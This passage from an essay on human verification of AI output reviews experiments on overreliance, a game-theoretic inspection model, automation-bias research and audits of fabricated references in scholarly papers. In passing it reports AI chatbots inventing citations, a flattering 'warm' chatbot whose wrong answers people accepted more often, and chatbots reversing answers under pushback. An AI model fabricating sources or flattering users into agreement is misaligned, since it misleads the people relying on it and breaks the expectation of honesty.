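Making a check easier changes behaviour, at least in laboratory tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The team measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

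When participants saw only the suggested exit, they had to solve the maze to check it, and they accepted more wrong suggestions (overreliance) on medium mazes than on easy ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Wrong routes went through a wall, so the highlighting made errors easier to find. It reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. Overreliance was higher when the route was a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right"), which was harder to follow than the highlighting. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to an average of zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

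The team also varied the reward for being right. Among 114 participants, overreliance was lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. People in these studies responded to both the effort of checking and the reward for being right, as the formula predicts. They had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes, so they knew that errors were fairly common. A lawyer whose last ten briefs were fine has no such warning, and nothing visibly marks an invented case as false.

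Later experiments used more realistic tasks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of an AI whose responses were sometimes wrong and sometimes came with explanations or sources. They could open the sources but were asked not to run their own searches. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased trust in right and wrong answers alike, while sources made people less likely to accept the wrong ones. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) tested an editor that shows programmers the values their code produces as it runs. All six failures to validate AI-suggested code happened in the group without the editor, and one programmer in that group accepted a faulty suggestion without running it. The study was small, and the difference between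 the groups was not statistically significant.

Money has had less consistent effects. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus neither significantly increased their overall accuracy nor reduced overreliance. One likely reason is that the examples the AI got wrong were also harder for people, and a bonus can't help someone who can't find the error. The maze study is probably a better guide to existence checks, because its task was within people's ability and anyone can look up a citation.

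### When nobody else checks

All these experiments studied people working alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who can see what others do. At each step, a user solves a task without AI, accepts an AI answer unchecked, or verifies it. Users gradually learn how reliable the AI is, and accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive as more of their neighbours do it.

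With a weak AI and hard tasks, users verified about 29% of the time when their neighbours had no influence, but only 4% of the time when influence was moderate. Biswas then tried several remedies. Cutting the effort of verification by three quarters raised the rate only to 12% and did not reduce regret, the average gap between the choice a user made and the best one available. Weakening the pull of unchecked use by 40% raised the rate to 17%. When seeing their neighbours verify made verification more attractive to users, the rate reached 100% and regret fell by about two thirds.

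These results depend heavily on how strong Biswas made each influence. On a typical hard task, reducing the effort of verification adds about 0.11 to its appeal in the model's units. Imitation can add up to 0.3 to the appeal of unchecked use, so even effortless verification, worth about 0.15, could not fully offset it. The visibility remedy can add up to 1.0, more than three times the maximum effect of imitation. In a separate test under the same hard conditions, the effort of verification affected overreliance more than any other parameter. The simulation shows that easy checks can fail to prevent overreliance where unchecked use is the norm, but it can't establish how often that happens in real offices or laboratories.

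*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reports a related result for a single worker. In its model, when an employer rewards the checks it can observe, AI lowers the quality of work for a narrower range of worker abilities.

### The inspection game

The expected-loss formula treats the chance of being caught as a fixed number, like the chance of rain, but the people who catch fabrications also decide whether looking is worth their time. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argues that a driver deciding whether to speed is playing a game against the police, and that treating such an opponent as part of nature leads to wrong conclusions. His best-known conclusion is that, in equilibrium, changing the penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes.

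A version for citations has two players, a submitter and an inspector, such as an editor or opposing lawyer. The submitter skips the check with probability s. The inspector looks up the citations with probability i, loses K by doing so, and gains G from finding a fabrication. By assumption, either player who checks the citations finds every fabrication.

If submitters always checked, inspectors would find nothing and stop looking. Submitters would then stop checking, which would make inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is one in which each side is indifferent between its two options. For the submitter, the cost of checking must equal the expected loss from skipping, C = q × i × L. For the inspector, the cost of looking must equal the expected gain, K = s × q × G. Rearranging these gives

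$$i = \frac{C}{qL} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{K}{qG}$$

The submitter's loss L affects only the inspection rate. In the earlier brief example, with q at 26%, a loss of $50,000, an inspection cost of $300 and a gain of $3,000, inspectors look at about 2.3% of briefs and submitters skip the check on 38%. Doubling the loss halves the inspection rate but leaves the skipping rate at 38%. Halving the cost of inspection cuts the skipping rate to 19%.

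The submitter's own cost C doesn't affect the skipping rate either, so lowering C would only lead to fewer inspections. The share of briefs that contain a fabrication is s × q, which equals K/G, or 10% here. A better model does not change that share until q falls below 10%. Inspection is then no longer worthwhile, so every submitter skips the check. If q were 3%, 3% of briefs would contain a fabrication.

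These results assume that the loss exceeds C/q, about $1,150 in the example. Below that, a submitter would skip the check even if inspection were certain, so raising a trivial fine above that level does change behaviour. The results also assume that each side knows roughly how often the other skips or inspects, and responds to it. Bianco objects in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) that the game should be repeated, which would suit lawyers who appear before the same judges for years.

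Laboratory tests support only half of the theory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that heavier punishment reduces inspection, as the game predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Fines therefore probably deter some people. They should deter more if a court or journal commits to inspecting a fixed share of documents regardless of what it finds, because the inspection rate would no longer fall as fines rise. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes random audits of accepted papers on these grounds, arguing that even a low audit rate can make the expected loss from fabrication exceed the gain.

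The game is most useful for showing how much depends on the inspector. An opposing lawyer can win a case by exposing a fake, so G is large, but a volunteer reviewer gains almost nothing from finding one. If K is greater than q × G, inspection is never worthwhile, so nobody checks and the size of the fine makes no difference.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because the consequences of not checking outweigh the effort of checking. It cites sanctions against lawyers and court orders requiring them to certify their AI use. This evidence shows that courts punish some of the lawyers they catch, but not how many lawyers check.

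### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers may also compare the cost of checking with the time that AI saved them. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that a lawyer who checks properly will often find little of that saving left. The argument has six steps:

1. Language models reproduce patterns in text and have no built-in connection to facts, so any output could be false.
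2. Users cannot see how a model reached its answer, so they cannot tell which outputs are safe to leave unchecked.
3. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify whatever they use.
4. The net value of an AI tool is the efficiency it brings minus the cost of verifying its output.
5. The more important the output, the more important it is to verify it, so costs are highest in the most valuable work.
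6. Automated checkers do not solve the problem, because they may have the same flaws.

In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj hypothesizes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. If he is right, a lawyer who adopted AI to save time can often save it only by skipping the check. The duty in the third step does not depend on the error rate, so it still applies when models improve and the expected loss shrinks.

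*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, is the main reply to Yuvaraj. It objects that Yuvaraj has no studies of practitioners or measurements of how long their tasks take. It also argues that lawyers already have to verify everything, including junior colleagues' work, and that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from nothing. It adds that many litigators never read the cases they rely on. A reader commented that AI does create extra work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which doesn't happen with cases taken from a textbook.

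Neither side has timed any lawyers, but separating the two kinds of check settles part of the dispute. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI that does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations, and estimates that verifying them could take eight hours or more. At two minutes each, looking up whether the 25 cases exist takes 50 minutes. The remaining time is spent reading the cases to see whether they support the argument, which a careful lawyer has to do wherever the citations came from. The extra work that AI creates is therefore mostly the existence check, which is too short to cancel out a saving of several hours. The sixth step is also weak for the existence check, because a lookup in a case database compares the citation with a list of real decisions and needs no language model.

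The paradox is more plausible for work that needs full review. Lijo compares two figures that OpenAI published for GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, GPT-5 speeds up the work by a factor of 1.12 to 1.39, so an hour's work takes 43 to 54 minutes. For that model, now more than a year old, review and repair used up most, but not all, of the time saved. A user who skipped the review would have kept nearly all of that time and passed the errors on.

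## How trust replaces checking

An author who skips a four-cent scan of a reference list has probably never weighed the cost, because people who trust a source rarely ask whether they should check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring". The more one person trusts another, the less they watch what the other does. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of watching the repair.

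Nobody could check everything they are told, so trusting without checking is mostly useful. A car owner finds out about a bad repair when the car breaks down, but a fabricated citation causes no such obvious failure, and a person who relies on one may never learn that it is fake.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. Early research concerned pilots and process-plant operators, who monitor automatic systems and step in when one fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. Their account, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), is that people have limited attention and are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have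 a lot to think about.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case that ChatGPT invented. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an editor approves a fake reference that the citation checker missed.

Automation bias may be weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming the bias applies to lawyers and scholars. However, expertise helps less with invented citations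 than with most errors, because a lawyer can know the law well and still not know whether a plausible case exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

### What a run of correct answers teaches

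Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours looking up every citation in ten briefs with 30 citations each. If an AI tool fabricated 0.1% of the citations, there is a 74% chance that the lawyer finds no fakes. The lawyer would then naturally conclude that checking is a waste of time, but a lawyer who stops checking no longer learns how often the tool is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no fakes is only 5%, so nearly every lawyer who checked would learn that the tool invents cases.

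Direct evidence of this learning is limited. Ding and colleagues expected people to check less as they worked through ten questions, but found no trend. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also found no decline in the use of outside sources over six questions. Both experiments took most people around 20 minutes, which may be too short for a habit to fade.

The evidence over longer periods is only suggestive. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (correlation 0.33). One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But people who trust chatbots may use them more for that reason. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed people at a German university institute three times over six months. The share using AI daily rose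 from 52% to 96%, while respondents' confidence that they could prove an answer right fell for the harder problems. Each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, and the team ran no significance tests.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists search for targets that are rarely present. In laboratory versions of their task, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer, with no other change, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

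A leading explanation for why people miss rare targets is that those who expect few targets demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. Boredom may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers regularly asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity.

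This research applies best to people who are already checking. Someone who has confirmed 30 references in a row may skip the last nine, accept a record whose title only roughly matches, or explain away a failed search, as Schwartz did with *Varghese*. The research applies less well to someone who never looks anything up, because a fake citation looks like a real one, whereas anyone who looks at the right spot can see a T.

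Feedback complicates the comparison further. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead started to count doubtful items as targets as real targets became rarer. Reviewers seldom learn which fakes they missed, so they might question more genuine references when fakes are rare. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and their participants still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

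The "rare" targets in these laboratory studies were also far more common than fabricated references. Targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, while İlter found fabrications in 0.14% of references. The experiments make it plausible that a person checking a long list by hand will miss some fakes, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

### Citations that few people open

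In March 2024, Ding and colleagues tested 303 people recruited online to see how citations affect trust. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The team cut the answers to three sentences at most before participants read them. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with every answer. For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links were valid, meaning they came from a Google search on the answer. The other 87 saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it showed the web address.

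Citations raised the average trust rating from 7.73 for answers without any to 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a single citation had about as much effect as five.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%). That figure overstates how much they checked, because hovering over a citation number counted even if the person never opened the page. Participants received a flat two dollars and had little reason to care whether an answer was right, so people with more at stake might check more often.

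Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, which fits the idea of anti-monitoring. Doubt may have led them to check, but seeing an irrelevant address may also have caused some of the doubt. Yet participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot noticeably less on later questions.

Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that valid citations raise trust in an answer and that random ones raise it less, if at all. The abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random is stronger than this evidence supports. In the regression, having citations added 0.39 points to an answer's rating and having random ones took away 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. The paper reports no test of that difference, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance could explain it. The paper does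 report that random-citation answers that participants checked averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and that this difference was not significant.

Knowing that they could look up a cited source seems to reassure readers enough that most don't. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight chatbot users interviewed said of an answer with a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although the same person had previously received links to websites that didn't exist.

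*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found similarly little checking among 12 students who used nine chatbots from mid-2025. Although the students were told to judge whether each answer was accurate, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every chatbot. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

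### Work that looks finished

People may also check less when a chatbot produces something that looks complete. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used the company's Claude models to classify 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

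Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. As the company acknowledges, these are correlations, and the two kinds of conversation differ in other ways. For example, someone designing an app has fewer facts to check than someone asking about history. Anthropic also saw only the chats, so a user who ran the code or showed the draft to a colleague would count as not having checked. This matters especially for citations, because a lawyer would normally look up a case on Westlaw, outside the chat. The 3.7-point gap is therefore weak evidence about whether users check that a cited source exists, though it is consistent with the idea that people are less likely to question polished work.

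### Doubting chatbots but believing the answer

If trust displaces checking, making people less trusting should make them check more. Many companies attach a warning to their chatbots for this reason. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on such measures, focusing on chatbots that organisations such as airlines, hospitals and employers offer under their own names. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Researchers have therefore mostly had to guess from people's final decisions whether those people doubted or checked the answer.

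General warnings did little to reduce people's reliance on AI answers in the studies reviewed. Medical students who saw the standard message that ChatGPT can make mistakes were about as likely to take its diagnostic advice as students who did not. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three tasks.

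An organisation's name might make people trust a chatbot more, but Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots. They mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer.

### Do people who trust less check more?

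Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did when they could easily check a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on about half of them. Participants could ask it more questions, press a button for a Google search, or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

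Habit seems to have mattered most. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, presumably because its wrong answers looked just like its right ones. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to use outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions. But the team measured trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

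Some participants used a "warm" chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They checked its answers about as often as other participants checked a neutral chatbot's, but they agreed with its wrong answers more often. Participants who visited more ordinary websites to check answers were not reliably more accurate. The team had picked questions on which websites conflict, so this result applies less to citations, which a reader can compare with a register.

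Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no link between trust and checking. The survey asked 153 frequent chatbot users how far they agreed with two statements, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), which rules out more than a weak tendency for trusting respondents to report less checking. About 67% said they double-check, and 37% said they generally trust the answers. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response". Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people can maintain even when they trust the tool.

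If Pyae is right, a lawyer who files an invented case may trust ChatGPT no more than a colleague who catches one does. The colleague may just have the habit of looking up every case. The finding also shows a problem with defining trust as anti-monitoring. If trust means not checking, it can't explain why people don't check. Trust can be a cause only if it is an attitude that researchers can measure separately from checking, as Pyae tried to do.

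The survey measured each attitude with one question, which adds noise and pushes correlations towards zero. Most respondents were students, largely in computing and engineering, and all described their own behaviour. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so a modest link is still possible. The survey also asked about trust in general, and Blanchard and colleagues' review suggests that people can treat a particular answer differently.

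People probably also overstate how much they check. The 67% in Pyae's survey is far above the 9.77% of answers that Ding and colleagues saw people check, although Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on. Of the 1,000 American AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed in May 2025, 39 said they never verified responses and 14 said they always did. Someone who checks only sometimes can still miss a false citation in a brief with 30 of them.

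Pyae's results and Yazan and colleagues' both suggest that some people check routinely, whatever they are looking at, which makes the apparent conflict between the results easier to reconcile. Trust probably matters most for everyone else, who look something up only if it seems wrong. A fabricated citation rarely seems wrong, so these people are likely to accept it even if they have doubts about AI in general.

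### Asking a chatbot to confirm

Some people who doubt an answer ask the chatbot about it, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. This feels like a check because the user gets a direct answer to a direct question. The answer may also sound as if the chatbot has already done the checking. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took a high confidence rating to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. In their survey, asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common ways of verifying an answer.

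What a "yes" is worth depends on how often the chatbot would say it about a fake:

$$\frac{P(\text{fake} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{fake})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{real})}$$

If the chatbot confirms fake cases almost as often as real ones, the last fraction is close to one and the user has learned almost nothing. The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fake.

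| Check | Real citations confirmed (of 900) | Fakes confirmed (of 100) | Share of confirmed citations that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, from memory | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| Different chatbot, from memory | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Lookup in a register | 855 | 1 | 0.1% |

Before any check, 10% of the citations are fake, and the share is barely lower among those the first chatbot confirms. Asking a different chatbot helps more because it doesn't make all the same mistakes. But models are trained on much of the same text, so both may confirm the same invented case. A "no" can also be misleading, since chatbots sometimes change their answers when users push back. One of Pyae's respondents grew suspicious when a chatbot apologised and changed its position after a complaint.

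Asking a model the same question several times can still expose some fabrications without any outside source. Blanchard and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that does this by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. A user can do something similar by opening a new chat and asking what the court decided in a case, without mentioning the first answer. If the two accounts conflict, the user needs to look up the case. Agreement doesn't rule out an error, because the model may be repeating the same one.

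Other AI tools seem to help with some questions. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted more AI sources besides the one on the page were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these sources more. Many such tools also search the web, so they could bring in new evidence.

Asking a chatbot whether a cited source exists counts as a check when the chatbot looks the citation up in a register and the user opens the record it found and compares the names with those in the citation.

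## How fabricated references pass authors, reviewers and editors

Before a reference appears in a journal article, usually one author adds it to the draft, the co-authors read the draft, reviewers assess the paper and an editor accepts it. Many papers are first posted on a preprint server, where moderators screen them. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 147,000 fabricated references got into just four collections of papers in 2025.

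### Counting references that match nothing

The four collections contain 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, with 111 million references. Three are preprint servers: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, from which the team took a 10% sample.

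The team searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed websites and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% of references without a match. Extracting the titles a second time cut this to 1.54%, and the team looked up the remaining references on Google Scholar.

Some real references fail every one of these steps, so a missing match doesn't prove that a reference is fake. But the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the normal rate of errors and attribute the excess to AI. They use a regression, but the idea is simple:

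$$\text{fabricated references in month } t \approx (u_t - u_0) \times n_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the unmatched share in that month, $u_0$ is the share before chatbots, and $n_t$ is the number of references. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
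| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 for the whole year assumes that the trend continued to December. Nearly two thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central, the only one of the four made up of peer-reviewed articles.

The method would overcount if ordinary errors became more common after 2022, for example because authors cited more new papers that the indexes had not yet added. However, manuscripts whose wording shows more signs of AI use also have more unmatched references, as we would expect if AI were the cause. The audit also undercounts because it accepts real titles with invented authors. It also accepts any title that Google Scholar lists as cited by several papers, even if nobody can find the work, so it counts a fake reference as real once the fake has spread.

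### What authors do with references

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers to find out why authors miss these references. They posted the survey on social media, emailed 300 authors and conference committee members, and received 94 valid responses. Thirty-nine respondents (41.5%) said they paste reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

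Most of these researchers were probably aware of the risk. Among the AI users, 41.3% said they come across hallucinated citations often or very often, and 76.6% of all respondents called such citations a major problem or a critical crisis.

Authors may paste unchecked reference entries from sources other than chatbots. Most respondents (72.6%) get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 17.9% export them from publishers' sites, and 4.8% copy them from other papers. Pasting an entry from an index is a reasonable shortcut as long as the index is correct.

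The survey is small, so the true share of researchers who paste entries unchecked could be anywhere from about 32% to 52% from sampling error alone. People who answer a survey about citations may also differ from other researchers. Respondents probably overstated their diligence, since 86.7% reported verifying citations while 41.5% admitted to pasting entries unchecked. Xu and colleagues read the figures as a guide to what researchers consider normal, which seems right.

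### What moderators catch

Preprint moderators are the first outsiders to see many papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected as in accepted manuscripts. Still, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation.

arXiv does not ask its moderators to audit reference lists, so most of what they catch they probably catch by accident, by rejecting papers that are weak in other ways. This indirect filter does have some effect. If both of these figures cover the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones.

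### What reviewers and journals catch

Of the 30 people who answered Xu and colleagues' questions for reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 59% to 88%. Some of the 23 may still look up a few references.

When researchers were asked who bears primary responsibility for accurate citations, 91.5% named authors, 3.2% reviewers and 2.1% publishers. Reviewers also have reasons to hurry. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that organisers of the main conferences on natural language processing can reject a reviewer's own submissions if their reviews are late.

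Journals remove few of the fabricated references in the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Reviewers and editors probably caught at most the other 14.7%, because authors also drop references when they revise or shorten a paper. The comparison excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't count any fabricated references that peer review kept out that way.

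Fabricated references are only slightly less common in more prestigious journals. Among biomedical journals grouped by scientific impact, the top tenth had markedly fewer and the bottom tenth markedly more. Between those groups, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Sakai and colleagues found weak evidence that reviewers filter out some papers with fabricated references. Their program flagged at least one suspicious reference in 24% to 30% of preprints released while under review in 2025, compared with 16.5% of accepted papers from 2024 and 2025. However, only about one in ten of the flagged accepted papers contained a fabricated reference, so the gap may mostly be due to messier reference lists in submissions. Fewer than a fifth of authors in the two largest review rounds of 2025 released their preprints, and those who did may not be typical.

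Some references that survived peer review were obviously fake. GPTZero's checker found 100 fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of them as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One reference listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and its identifier as "to be updated", and another was credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe".

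Three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper, and the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions. Anyone who read the reference list should have noticed the author name "Firstname Lastname" without looking anything up. The authors clearly did not read their list closely. The reviewers probably didn't either, but authors revise their papers after acceptance and may have added some of these references then.

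About a third of the 100 fake references Ansari classified carried an identifier belonging to a different paper. A reviewer who clicks on one of these sees a real paper, and has to compare the titles to notice the problem. This finding is more useful than his argument that fakes get past reviewers because each combines several kinds of deception. All 100 did so in his classification, but the categories make this almost inevitable, because a completely invented reference needs an invented title, which counts as a second kind if it sounds plausible. He also did not test how reviewers respond to the references.

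Fabricated references are rarely corrected after publication. In a May 2026 *Lancet* letter, *Fabricated citations*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues identified 2,810 biomedical papers that contained them. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Many of the papers were recent and the publishers may not have known about the fabrications, so the figure mainly shows how rarely readers had noticed a fake reference and got it corrected.

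### Why the audits give different rates

Audits of published papers have found rates of fabrication ranging from a fraction of a percent to several percent, partly because the audits count different things. The table compares four audits. The NeurIPS figures come from Shmatko, Adam and colleagues' *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, and most details of Topaz and colleagues' audit come from CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

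| Audit | What counts as fabricated | What the audit covers | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | A work that doesn't exist, or a largely wrong author list | Accepted papers at three AI conferences and one security conference | About 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security have at least two |
| Sakai and colleagues | No such work found, or at least two key details that match no reliable source | 17,842 papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | 295 papers (1.65%) have at least one; 2.59% in 2025 |
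| Shmatko and colleagues | A reference the checker can't find and an employee judges to be a probable hallucination | 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 53 papers (1.1%) have at least one |
| Topaz and colleagues | A title found in none of four databases | 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2,810 papers (0.11%) have at least one; 0.22% in 2025 |

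Two of the audits cover NeurIPS 2025. Russinovich and colleagues report that about 5% of papers have at least two fabricated references, while GPTZero found at least one in only 1.1%. Russinovich and colleagues also count references that cite real papers with largely wrong author lists, and they call their findings "likely" hallucinations. GPTZero counted only references that an employee had confirmed were fabricated, so it probably missed some.

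False alarms could also explain part of the gap. If a checker wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine references, about 6% of papers with 39 genuine references would have two or more flags. But Russinovich and colleagues excluded minor errors such as a wrong year or venue, and false alarms alone would not explain why they found increases at several conferences after ChatGPT's release.

The gap is even larger in biomedicine, where Topaz et al. and Zhao et al. both studied PubMed Central. Topaz et al. found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, about half of what Zhao et al. estimate for August 2025 alone. In late 2025, Topaz et al.'s rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao et al.'s 0.27%.

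Topaz and colleagues probably counted too few fabricated references, mainly because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, as HealthDay reports. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it was checked only if it carried another paper's identifier. Most fabricated references are probably in the excluded 23%. Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not estimate how many fabricated references they missed. Their count is therefore better evidence that the problem exists and is growing than of its size.

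Sakai and colleagues' figure is also a minimum. They considered only references that mention arXiv or their field's own conferences, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fake. Other audits of computing papers found similar rates. *Testing Our Foundations* found at least one fabricated reference in 2.3% of papers at a 2026 computing education conference, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found citations to nonexistent papers in up to 6% of papers at some 2025 conferences. İlter's corrected audit of survey papers on language models, however, found fabrications in only 0.14% of references.

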